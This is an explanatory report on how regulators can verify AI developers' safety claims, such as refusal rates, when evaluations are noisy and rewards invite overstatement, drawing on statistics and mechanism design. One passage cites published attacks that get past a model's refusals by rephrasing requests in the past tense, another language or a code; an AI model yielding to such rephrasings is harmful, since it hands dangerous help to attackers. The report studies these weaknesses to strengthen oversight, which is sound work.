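# Verifying Safety Claims Under Incentive Schemes When Evaluations Are Noisy

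## The claim, the reward and the imperfect test

Governments, large buyers and prize-givers sometimes reward firms for the safety of their products, for example with permission to sell, a subsidy, a prize or lighter regulation. Any of these rewards gives a firm a reason to overstate how safe its product is. Whoever gives the reward will want to test the firm's claim, but tests are sometimes wrong. Designing the reward and the test together requires both statistics, which deals with how much a test result can establish, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and act in their own interest.

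In this report's running example, a developer tells a regulator that its AI system refuses 95% of dangerous requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer receives a reward only if the regulator believes the figure. The developer is the claimant, which states its own safety level and gains if others accept the statement. The regulator is the verifier, which sets the rules and decides whether to accept the claim. An auditor may test the system for either of them.

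Developers already publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its July 2026 model Claude Opus 5 reported high "harmless response rates" on harmful requests. For its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and engaged some external testers. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, states that benchmark results increasingly influence regulatory decisions and recommends asking what exactly a firm claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. In the running case, a "dangerous request" could be one blunt sentence or a long, deceptive conversation, and a "refusal" could include an answer that gives half the instructions with a warning attached. The 95% figure has no definite meaning until the regulator defines both terms.

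Once the claim has a meaning, the true level is how often the system really refuses. The developer knows this level better than the regulator does, because it trained the system, has run its own tests for months and has seen failures that it never published. Economists call this private information. The developer can have it without knowing the true level exactly, as its own tests are imperfect too.

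The regulator first announces the rules: what counts as a refusal, how it will test, what score a claimant must reach (the pass mark), and what happens after a pass or a fail. The developer then makes its claim, the regulator or its auditor runs the test, and the reward or penalty follows. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same order for an auction that rewards safety. Because the developer already knows the rules, it chooses its claim and prepares its system with them in mind.

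Three concepts from economics describe what the regulator can hope for and what limits it. A scheme is truthful, or "incentive compatible", if stating the true level is the claimant's best choice. Under a truthful scheme, a developer at 93% gains nothing by saying 95%, so the regulator can rely even on claims it never tests. Limited liability is a cap on what a claimant can lose, often no more than the reward itself. A regulator that checks few claims would want to compensate with very heavy penalties, which a small company cannot pay. Commitment is the verifier's ability to bind itself in advance to the audits and penalties it announces. Without commitment, a regulator that expects honest claims has a reason to save the cost of testing them, and a developer that foresees this has less reason to be honest.

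### What a score can show

Suppose the regulator puts 400 dangerous requests to the system and counts 380 refusals. The score is 95%. With a different 400 requests the count would probably have been a little higher or lower, and the standard error measures how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. For items that the system either passes or fails, the standard error of the score is

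√(p(1−p)/n),

where p is the share of passes and n the number of items. Here it is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 92.9% to 97.1%. (That the confidence level and the refusal rate are both 95% is a coincidence.) If the regulator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. A score of 95% on 400 items is therefore what one might well see from a developer at 93%, and equally from one at 97%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

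The calculation assumes that the items are independent, but test-writers often produce many variants of one request. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 400 requests were 40 families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 210 independent requests, and the standard error would rise to 1.5 points.

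The interval also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it with fewer than a few hundred items (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation). The test here has 400 items, not far above that threshold, and only 20 of them are failures. The Wilson interval, which behaves better near 0% and 100%, runs from 92.4% to 96.7%. The difference is small here, but it would not be if the regulator wanted separate scores for weapons, hacking and fraud from 50 items each. With 50 refusals out of 50, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero, even though the true level is still uncertain.

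The rule of three is a better tool for a test without failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because a system with failure rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/f. A clean run of 400 thus supports a claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 request in 133. A stronger claim about the worst category, such as that the system helps with fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests for making a pathogen, takes about 30,000 clean trials. Kaur gives the exact number as 29,956, compared with 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 299 for 1 in 100. A system ten times worse than the claim, with one failure in every 1,000 requests, would get through 400 items without a failure about two-thirds of the time.

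Kaur does not conclude from this that safety benchmarks are worthless. Seven of the eight public test suites in the paper have enough items to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but even the largest, with 2,100 items, is too small to rule out 1 in 1,000. The trials must also be independent. If an expert sends a system a hundred probes and adapts each one to the previous answer, Kaur counts them as one trial.

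However many items a test has, its score estimates the refusal rate only on requests like those in the test. If people send different requests in actual use, even a perfect score sets no upper bound on the failure rate there. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, one of them the 400-item HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, but a claim about dangerous requests depends more on how closely the test sets match what attackers send, which has not been measured.

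### Noise and miscalibration

The score equals the true level plus error, and the error has two parts that need different remedies. Noise is random error that averages out over many runs. Miscalibration is systematic error that stays the same however often the regulator repeats the test.

Part of the noise comes from the choice of items and part from the system itself, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests switched at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. These flips are less of a problem for the regulator than the percentages suggest, because they partly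 cancel across hundreds of requests and the standard error already allows for them. Averaging several answers to each request reduces their effect further. The percentages also may not apply to the leading systems, which are far larger than the models Larsen tested.

The flips make the claim ambiguous. If a system refuses a request on four tries out of five, it is unclear whether to count that request as refused. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 requests after sampling five answers to each. A reader can calculate the share of requests that went wrong but not the share of answers, which is closer to what users experience.

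For miscalibration, consider who decides whether an answer counts as a refusal. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so auditors often hand the work to another language model, the automated judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's mistakes shift the score. Applied to the running case, their formula becomes

expected score = t × a + (1 − t) × b,

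where t is the true refusal rate, a the share of real refusals that the judge marks as refusals, and b the share of harmful answers that it wrongly marks as refusals. Take a judge that recognises every refusal but also passes half of the harmful answers. A system that truly refuses 90% of requests then has an expected score of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, which is 95%. More requests will only bring the score closer to the wrong number.

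The judge's errors can also lower a developer's score. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones. With that judge, a developer whose system refuses 95% of dangerous requests should expect a score of 87%. A ten-point improvement in the true refusal rate would raise the expected score by only six points, which weakens the reward for improving. The size of the shift is also hard to guess. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that different judges often disagree about the same output, and that judges are less reliable on unsafe financial advice than on overt content such as violence. A regulator that misjudges how often its judge errs is miscalibrated in a second sense, because it will draw the wrong conclusion from a score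 even after trying to correct for the judge's errors.

### False passes and false alarms

Whatever its source, an error does harm by producing a wrong decision. Suppose the regulator requires a true refusal rate of 95% and passes any system that refuses at least 380 of the 400 requests. The percentages below assume independent items and an accurate judge.

| | True level meets the standard (here exactly 95%) | True level falls short (here 93%) |
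|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | Correct pass: 56% | False pass: 7% |
| Fails the test | False alarm: 44% | Correct fail: 93% |

An honest developer exactly at the standard fails almost half the time, and a longer test barely helps, because the developer's score is about as likely to land just below the pass mark as just above it. A developer at 97% fails only about once in a hundred tests. A longer test makes a great difference for the developer at 93%, which would practically never pass a test of 4,000 requests with the pass mark still at 95%.

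Miscalibration changes these figures far more than noise does. With an accurate judge, a system at 90% passes the 400-item test less than 0.1% of the time. With the judge that misses half of the harmful answers, the same system passes 56% of the time. Even when the test is lengthened to 4,000 requests, it still passes about half the time.

### What the reward changes

So far, this report has treated the developer as a fixed object that the regulator measures, but the developer also decides whether to be tested.

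The share of passes that are false depends on who applies. Suppose there are 100 applicants, half at 95% and half at 93%. By the figures in the table, about 28 of the first half pass and about 3 of the second, so roughly one pass in ten is false. If the reward is worth $10 million, a 7% chance of it is worth some $700,000 to a developer at 93%, which should apply if applying costs less than that and there is no penalty for failing. If 450 more developers at 93% apply for this reason, more than 30 systems below the standard will pass alongside the same 28 good ones. Most passes will then be false, even though the test is no worse than before. A heavy penalty for failing would deter many of these applicants, but it would also fall on the honest developer at 95%, which fails 44% of the time and may decide not to apply.

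The reward also affects what developers claim. Without a reward, a developer at 93% has no particular reason to report any other figure. If only a claim of 95% earns the reward and a false claim carries no penalty, developers at 93%, 90% and 80% will all claim 95%, and the regulator cannot use the claim to tell them apart. A developer may even have evidence for its false claim. If one at 93% privately runs ten independent tests of 400 requests each, it has about an even chance of scoring 95% or better on at least one of them, and it can publish that result.

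After the rules are announced, the developer may use the time before the test to make the system safer, as the regulator hopes. It may instead train the system on the requests in a public test set, or on close copies. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm behind them, and cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request into the past tense, another language or a code. Training only on the wordings raises the score without changing the true level of safety. For the regulator this is miscalibration, since more items of the same kind will not reveal it, but here the developer causes the error deliberately, and a larger reward encourages more of it.

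## Predicting what bidders will do when scores are noisy

A regulator has to predict how developers will respond to a reward before it announces one. Economists do this by writing down what a bidder gains and spends at each level of safety, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no bidder would gain by changing only its own choice. Bornstein and colleagues find the equilibrium of their safety auction, CIRCA, for a test that never errs. Their solution is a useful baseline, but most of it changes when the scores are noisy.

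### The auction with a perfect test

The regulator sets a safety threshold, ε, for example a refusal rate of 95%. Safer systems cost more to build, so the threshold has a price, p_ε, which is the cost of just reaching it. Each developer's bid is the amount it decides to spend on safety. This money goes into training and testing, not to the regulator, and the developer cannot recover it if the regulator turns the system down. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers also pay.

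The regulator tests every system, rejects those below the threshold and pairs the others at random. Both developers in a pair may deploy their systems, and each values deployment at vᵈ. The developer of the safer system also wins a premium worth vᵖ, such as a tax credit or a faster approval. Each developer knows its own two values but only the distribution of its rivals' values. Bornstein and colleagues scale all amounts so that a developer's total value, vᵈ + vᵖ, lies between 0 and 1, and they assume that the premium makes up at most half of that total.

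Suppose first that there is no premium. A developer that bids b gets −b if it misses the threshold and vᵈ − b if it reaches it. A bid below p_ε is wasted, and spending more than p_ε brings no further gain. Every developer that enters therefore bids exactly p_ε, and those with vᵈ below p_ε stay out. This result, Theorem 1 in the paper, reflects a familiar weakness of minimum standards, which is that they give developers no reason to exceed them.

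The premium gives developers a reason to go further, because a slightly higher bid beats a few more rivals. To find the equilibrium, Bornstein and colleagues suppose that developers with larger premiums bid more. Write F(v) for the share of rivals whose premium is worth v or less. A developer that bids like one with premium v then beats a random rival with probability F(v). When it raises its bid to match a slightly higher v, its chance of winning rises at the rate f(v), the density of premiums at that point. At the best bid, the extra cost just equals vᵖ times this gain. A developer with a premium of zero has no reason to exceed p_ε. Adding up the increments from there gives Theorem 2:

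b* = p_ε + vᵖF(vᵖ) − ∫F(z)dz,

where the integral runs from 0 to vᵖ. The second term is the premium times the chance of winning it. The integral is the part of this expected gain that the developer keeps, and it spends the rest on safety.

Bornstein and colleagues work out a case in which total values, and the share of each that comes from the premium, are uniformly distributed. Suppose that p_ε = 0.5 and a developer has vᵈ = 0.6 and vᵖ = 0.2. F(0.2) is then about 0.555, so the expected premium is 0.111. The integral is half of that, which makes the bid about 0.555. If one unit stands for $100 million, the developer spends $55.5 million, compared with $50 million under a bare threshold. Its expected gain still rises from 0.1 to 0.155. For the same reason, the premium draws in new entrants. A developer with vᵈ = 0.47 would lose money under the bare threshold but makes a small gain with a premium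 of 0.2.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises bids by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a bare threshold. These are best read as upper figures, because the two schemes attract similar numbers of developers when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive, and the rise in bids can also be smaller. With the threshold priced at 0.5 and uniform values, the paper's formula gives an average bid of about 0.56, a rise of 12%. Both gains come from simulations that draw valuations from assumed distributions, so they are not evidence of how real developers behave. The 20% is also a rise in spending, and how much safety it adds depends on the cost curve, which the model assumes only to slope upwards. The one experiment with real systems supports that assumption for fairness in image classifiers rather than for safety. Adding training data on a minority group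 made the error rates of different groups more equal.

Bornstein and colleagues also assume that the developer's test data and the regulator's come from the same distribution, and they define a system's level as its average score over that distribution. This removes both the random variation from drawing a limited set of test items and any difference between the two parties' tests. They further assume that the regulator ranks each pair of systems without error, so the safer one always wins. In the appendix, they leave a realistic evaluation protocol to future work. They suggest that developers could give the regulator access to the model or hand over its weights (the numbers that define it), and that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers truthful.

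Theorem 1's prediction depends heavily on this perfect checking. In the 400-request test described earlier, a developer exactly at the standard fails 44% of the time. A developer that expects such a test would probably spend more than p_ε.

### A threshold with a noisy score

Let s be the true level that a bidder chooses, and let the score equal s plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The pass mark is the threshold ε itself. The chance of passing is then

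Φ((s − ε)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a perfect test this chance jumps from 0 to 1 at ε, but with noise it climbs gradually. If passing is worth v and each unit of safety costs c, the bidder keeps improving its system until

v·φ((s − ε)/σ)/σ = c,

where φ is the normal density, the familiar bell curve. The left side is what a little more safety adds to the expected reward. It is largest at the threshold, where a small improvement is most likely to turn a fail into a pass, and it fades on both sides.

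Suppose v = 1, c = 2, and the bidder starts 0.1 below the threshold. On this scale, 0.01 is one percentage point of refusal rate.

| Noise (σ) | Level the bidder chooses | Chance of passing | Expected reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly ε | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | ε + 0.083 | 95% | 0.59 |
| 0.12 | ε + 0.121 | 84% | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | ε + 0.113 | 77% | 0.35 |
| 0.18 | ε + 0.082 | 67% | 0.31 |
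| 0.20 | ε − 0.1 (no effort) | 31% | 0.31 |

Under moderate noise, the bidder aims for a higher safety level than the regulator requires, because an unlucky score would lose it the whole reward. As the noise grows, each improvement adds less to the chance of passing, so this safety margin stops growing and then shrinks. A little above σ = 0.19, the bidder stops investing in improvement altogether. The drop is sudden because a bidder that starts below the threshold must spend money on less effective improvements before it reaches the levels where improvement helps most. Once the total gain no longer justifies the cost, the bidder does best to stay at its starting level, where it still has a 31% chance of passing by luck at σ = 0.2.

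The normal density never exceeds about 0.4, so the equation has no solution when σ is greater than 0.4·v/c. With v = 1 and c = 2, that limit is 0.2, and doubling the reward would double it. The same amount of noise can therefore ruin the incentive in a scheme with small rewards but only produce a safety margin in one with large rewards.

Sampling error alone is usually below this limit. The 400-request test had a standard error of 1.1 percentage points (σ = 0.011). With that σ and the same reward and cost, the bidder would aim about 2.6 points above a 95% threshold, or slightly less because sampling error shrinks near 100%. At a true level of 80%, sampling error would reach 0.15 only if the test had about seven items.

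But a bidder may face much more uncertainty than that, because it may not know how the regulator will apply the standard. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied the same problem in law. In one example, a railroad decides how much to spend on preventing sparks that could set fire to neighbouring fields, without knowing what a court will call reasonable care. The uncertainty has two opposite effects. The railroad might escape liability even if it is careless, which weakens its reason to take care. But each additional precaution also lowers the chance that the court will find it liable, which can push it to take more care than is worthwhile. When the fine is a fixed amount, their condition for the railroad's choice has the same form as the bidder's, with the fine in place of the reward.

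Calfee and Craswell also show that these effects need not cancel, even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. In the table, the noise is symmetric, yet the bidder ends up anywhere from 0.12 above the threshold to 0.1 below it. So a regulator cannot assume that an unbiased test leaves behaviour unchanged.

They add that an error in measuring conduct has the same effect at the margin as doubt about the standard, so a bidder can combine the two. If doubt about what the regulator will count as a refusal shifts the effective threshold by a standard deviation of 0.10, and the test has noise of 0.05, the bidder's total uncertainty is about 0.11 (the square root of 0.10² + 0.05²). Removing the test noise would reduce that only to 0.10, so in this case a clear definition of refusal would help much more than a longer test.

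Noise also hurts bidders that meet the standard. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a small rise in uncertainty directly lowers a firm's profit by raising its risk of rejection, and that the firm gains almost nothing from adjusting its effort because its original choice was already the best one. They use this to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. In the table, the expected gain halves between σ = 0 and σ = 0.12, even though the bidder adjusts as well as it can.

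Because of this cost, fewer developers may enter than CIRCA predicts. Suppose there is no premium, and the developer with a deployment value of 0.6 must spend 0.5 to reach the threshold and 1 for each further unit of safety. With a perfect test, it gains 0.1 by entering. With σ = 0.02 it gains about half as much, and with σ = 0.05 even its best bid loses money, so it stays out. Which developers stay out affects where the regulator should set the pass mark, which the next section discusses.

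Pollution control offers field evidence for the safety margin. Bandyopadhyay, in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, used monthly records of plants' discharges across the United States from 1991 to 1999. Plants whose discharges varied more from month to month had lower median discharges, as expected if they were leaving room for a bad month. The comparison with a safety test is imperfect because the plants' pollution itself varied, whereas a noisy test mismeasures a level that has not changed. But a plant under a fixed limit faces much the same choice as the bidder in the upper rows of the table. The finding does not bear on the lower rows, where noise destroys the incentive.

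Noise can also distort incentives that don't depend on a pass mark. *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, by Chakraborty and McAfee, considers a speeding fine that rises ever more steeply with speed, enforced with a speedometer that is right on average but sometimes wrong. A reading that is too high adds more to the fine than an equally large error in the other direction takes off, so drivers face a higher expected fine than the designer intended. The paper proves that every possible schedule will work the same on readings as on true levels only if the measurement is free of error. A reward that rises in a straight line with the score is unaffected on average by unbiased noise, because the errors cancel. They generally don't cancel under a pass mark, where the reward jumps at a single score.

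### A contest with noisy scores

CIRCA's premium goes to the better of two systems, so what matters is the difference between two scores, and both contain noise. The standard analysis of such contests comes from labour economics. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied two workers who compete for a promotion when output depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Translated to safety, their condition for two identical bidders is

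premium × g(0) = marginal cost of safety,

where g is the density of the difference between the two bidders' noise, and g(0) is its value at zero. In equilibrium the two bidders choose the same level, so luck alone decides the winner. A small improvement then changes the result only when the two scores would otherwise have been almost tied, and g(0) measures how likely such a near tie is.

If each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. With σ = 0.05, g(0) is 5.6, so one more percentage point of safety raises the chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points. For a premium of 0.2, that increase is worth about 0.011. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.10 halves this incentive, and the regulator would have to double the premium to restore it. Effort also halves if the marginal cost of safety rises in proportion to effort, but it can fall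 much further if marginal cost is nearly flat.

The rule breaks down when noise is very small, because it would then imply an enormous incentive. Lazear and Rosen note that their equilibrium exists only if luck matters enough. With an almost perfect test, two identical bidders would each try to spend slightly more than the other, until the spending used up the premium and one of them preferred to drop out. CIRCA avoids this because its developers value the premium differently and do not know one another's values, so none can be sure that spending slightly more will win. Luck has the same effect in Lazear and Rosen's contest.

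A noisy version of CIRCA would contain both kinds of uncertainty, and Theorem 2 would no longer give the right bid, because it assumes the higher bidder always wins. Suppose a level of s costs exactly s. In the uniform example, the bids then put developers at levels between 0.50 and about 0.69. Under perfect testing, a developer at 0.555 would always beat a rival at 0.50, but it wins only 78% of the time with σ = 0.05 and 65% with σ = 0.10. As the noise becomes large compared with the spread of levels, who wins the premium becomes close to random. But the noisy threshold may also push the same developers to add a safety margin, so the total effect on safety could go either way. A regulator would have to calculate it for its own rewards, costs and test.

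The same difficulty arises in paying people who help build AI tests. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), an AI benchmark paper, analyses a contest between two reviewers who check the same item. A reviewer is willing to work harder if the cost of the extra effort is no more than the prize times the increase in the chance of winning. The paper's case for contest pay over flat pay therefore depends on effort raising that chance, which it may not do if the scores are very noisy or the quality bar is badly set.

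How much noise weakens a contest depends on its shape as well as its size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives a condition, proved by Drugov and Ryvkin in 2020, for comparing two kinds of noise. One produces at least as much effort as the other, whatever the number of players and prizes, if and only if its density is at least as high at every quantile. Doubling normal noise halves its density at every quantile, so it weakens incentives in every contest. Rare, large errors do less harm than the standard deviation suggests. If a test has σ = 0.05 on nine runs out of ten and σ = 0.5 on the tenth, perhaps because the automated judge sometimes breaks down, the overall standard deviation is more than three times what it would be without the breakdowns. But g(0) falls only from 5.6 to 4.7, because most comparisons are still precise. A regulator that looked only at the standard deviation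 would expect it to fall to 1.7.

The regulator may not know the shape of the noise, particularly with a new test. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2025) looks for the prizes that secure the most effort under the worst possible noise, given only a limit on how spread out the noise is, as measured by entropy. If the whole prize depends on one position in the ranking, the incentive disappears whenever near ties are rare at that position. The robust solution spreads the incentive over all the ranks. In a large contest, a bidder that outperforms a share z of the field should receive −log(1 − z) times the average prize, so the median bidder would get 0.69 times the average and one at the 90th percentile 2.3 times. Giving everything to the winner can secure much less effort in the worst case than the robust prizes. With quadratic effort costs, the loss is at most 35.5% with four bidders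 and 98.9% with ten.

Bornstein and colleagues propose a variant of CIRCA that divides the premium by rank, so that the median bidder receives half of it. This removes the luck of being paired with an unusually strong rival, but not the error in the scores. Prizes in this variant rise linearly with rank, from nothing at the bottom to twice the average at the top, while the robust schedule rises much more steeply near the top. The robust schedule may not be better for safety, because Drugov and Ryvkin assume identical bidders and maximise their effort. A regulator that worries mainly about the least safe system might prefer to keep stronger incentives at the bottom.

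A contest has one advantage over a threshold because an error common to all bidders does not change their order. If the regulator's judge adds three points to every score, unsafe systems may pass a fixed threshold, but the safer of two systems still tends to score higher. A contest gives less protection when the error also brings the scores closer together. For example, a judge that passes half of the harmful answers halves the gap between any two systems' expected scores, which weakens the incentive much as doubling the noise would. The higher scores offset part of this loss, because sampling error is smaller near 100%.

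Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Prize Spread and Noise in Elimination Tournaments*, tested the role of noise in a field experiment. They entered a random subset of 208 stores in two-round contests and varied how the prize money was divided between the rounds. Moving money to the second round improved performance in that round but lowered it in the first. The response was stronger in stores whose past performance had been more stable, as the theory predicts for contestants that face less noise. However, the overall effects were small, and shops competing on performance are very different from developers spending years on a safety system. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for any particular size.

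### What a winning score is worth

After the contest, the regulator may want to publish the winner's score or rely on it. That score will usually be too high, because the winner came top partly by being good and partly because the measurement errors happened to favour it.

Suppose that the true levels of bidders average 0.80 and vary with standard deviation τ, that the test noise has standard deviation σ, and that both are normally distributed. The best estimate of a bidder's true level is then

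0.80 + (score − 0.80) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the score back towards the average. If true levels and noise are equally spread, the fraction is one half. A system that scores 0.90 then has an expected level of 0.85, since half of its apparent lead is luck. If the regulator retested the system with fresh requests, it should expect a score of about 0.85. The drop would not be a sign that the system had deteriorated or that the developer had cheated.

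The overstatement grows with the number of bidders. With τ and σ both at 0.05, the better of two bidders scores 0.84 on average and has a true level of 0.82. The best of ten scores about 0.91, with a true level of about 0.85. The correction for a given score is the same regardless of the number of bidders, but winning scores are higher when there are more bidders, so the corrections are larger. A developer that submits many versions and reports only the best one inflates its score in a similar way, even without other bidders. A later section on gaming covers this.

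To apply the formula, the regulator has to estimate τ. It can do this from earlier rounds, because the variance of the scores is the sum of the variance of true levels and the variance of the noise. If past scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 and the test noise is known to be 0.05, then τ is about √(0.07² − 0.05²), or 0.05. If the regulator is wrong about the noise, its estimate of τ will also be wrong. For example, a regulator that believes the noise is only 0.02 would estimate τ at 0.067 and trust more than 90% of the winner's lead, when it should trust about half.

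The incentive scheme can also make an old estimate of τ wrong. Developers may have differed widely in safety before the reward existed. Once there is a threshold, many of them will aim for similar levels just above it, and the differences in their scores will be mostly noise. If τ falls to half of σ, a score of 0.90 in a field that averages 0.80 implies a level of only 0.82. In Lazear and Rosen's equilibrium, identical bidders all choose the same level, so the ranking carries no information about safety, although the contest may still have made every system safer.

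## Setting the pass mark when applicants choose whether to apply

So far, the pass mark has equalled the safety standard. A regulator can set it higher, so that unsafe systems rarely pass by luck. How much higher it should be depends on who applies, and developers decide whether to apply after seeing the pass mark.

### The guard band

Inspectors of physical goods face an easier version of this problem because they already have the item to test, such as a sample of waste water that may contain too much mercury. To allow for measurement error, they can leave a gap, called a guard band, between the legal limit and the readings they accept. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal measurement standards, covers such rules. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the British service that accredits laboratories, includes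 examples in which the inspector accepts an item only if the probability of a false acceptance is below a chosen maximum.

Suppose the regulator wants a system on the borderline of the 95% standard to pass no more than 5% of the time. A normally distributed score lands more than 1.645 standard errors above the true level 5% of the time. The 400-request test has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the pass mark must be

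95% + 1.645 × 1.1 points ≈ 96.8%.

That is slightly more than 387 refusals out of 400, so the developer needs 388. The exact probability that a borderline system reaches 388 is 3.6%. A system that refuses 93% of the time passes less than 0.1% of the time, down from 7% when the pass mark was 380.

The drawback is a large rise in false alarms:

| True level | Fails with a pass mark of 380 | Fails with a pass mark of 388 |
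|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44% | 96% |
| 97% | 1% | 42% |
| 98% | under 0.1% | 6% |

ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), another edition of the OIML guide, describes the choice as a balance between the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item and the producer's risk of losing a good one. A longer test reduces both risks. With 4,000 requests, the guard band shrinks to about 0.6 points and the pass mark falls to 95.6%. A developer at 97% would almost always pass.

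A guard band protects only against noise. OIML assumes that the inspector has already corrected for known systematic errors. With the automated judge that misses half of the harmful answers, a system at 93% has an expected score of 96.5% and is credited with at least 388 refusals in more than a third of tests.

The false-alarm figures also assume that the developer's level is fixed. In the threshold model of the previous section, a developer cares only about the distance between its level and the pass mark. If the regulator raises the pass mark by 1.8 points, a developer that still finds it worthwhile to enter will aim 1.8 points higher. The guard band then produces more safety rather than more failures, but the developer pays for the higher level, and some developers will no longer enter.

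### Applicants who weigh the odds

An inspector who knows what a factory usually produces can estimate how many accepted items will be bad, but a regulator cannot estimate this from past applicants if a new pass mark will attract different ones. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drug trial. A company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. The company can pay $10 million for a trial, which an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time.

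If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to receive 5% of that, or $5 million, for the $10 million it spends. It would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect to receive $50 million and gain $40 million on average, so it applies. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. On average, one of the 20 passes by luck, while the effective drug passes with probability 0.8. Ineffective drugs then make up 1/1.8, or 56%, of approvals.

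Write α for the chance that a bad product passes. A company that knows its product is bad expects to gain α × profit − cost, so it stays away if

α < cost / profit.

The limit is 10% when approval is worth $100 million, so the 5% test is strict enough, but when approval is worth $1 billion the limit falls to 1% and the same test is too lenient. Bates and colleagues also consider a test with a false-pass rate of 0.5%. Even with approval worth $1 billion, a company with an ineffective drug would then expect to get back only $5 million from its $10 million trial, so it would again choose not to apply.

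The rule also covers companies that keep trying, provided each attempt requires a fresh trial at full cost. A bad product then takes 1/α attempts on average to pass. If α is 0.5%, the company would spend an average of $2 billion on 200 trials to win $1 billion.

A stricter test also rejects more effective drugs. If the results are normally distributed and the trial stays the same size, cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.5% lowers an effective drug's chance of approval from 80% to about 46%. Effective drugs are still well worth submitting at that rate, but many of them never reach patients. A larger trial is better because it reduces the noise and makes it more expensive to try to pass an ineffective drug. If costs rise in proportion to size, a trial 50% larger costs $15 million. It can still approve 80% of effective drugs with a false-pass rate just under 1.4%. A company with an ineffective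 drug would then lose about $1 million on average.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, had already derived the ratio of cost to profit as a "minimax" rule, one that gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. Here the worst case is an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals, since anyone can invent thousands of worthless education reforms. If those proposals arrived regardless of the rules, the only safe policy would be to reject everything. But because testing costs money and proposers know how good their proposals are, a strict enough test deters the bad ones and still lets the regulator approve good ones. A regulator that holds beliefs about the pool of proposals approaches the same rule as the share it believes to be bad approaches 100%.

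This gives a reason for conventional test levels, which are otherwise hard to justify. According to Tetenov, an ordinary weighing of errors supports a 5% level only if a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. If the harm also depends on how bad the product is, the factor rises to 102.

### How strict are drug trials?

Bates and colleagues apply the rule to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval standards, using a cost of $50 million for the final stage of trials. Dividing that cost by the chance that a placebo passes gives the profit from approval at which a company would break even, on average, by testing a drug it knows is ineffective.

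| Evidence for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit at which a bluff breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | about $1 billion |

The usual requirement of two successful trials is strict enough for all but the most profitable drugs, while the loosest standard is too lenient even for fairly ordinary ones. Under the loosest standard, a placebo would bring an expected gain of $444 million if approval led to a profit of $10 billion. Bates and colleagues say this standard is looser than the FDA's typical practice, but they point to the approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

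By contrast, Tetenov's *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) gives a limit of about 15% for an average late-stage trial. Bates and colleagues use the same formula but apply it to unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. Their choice is better for deterrence because, even if the average applicant is honest, the company most tempted to bluff is one with a cheap trial and a large market.

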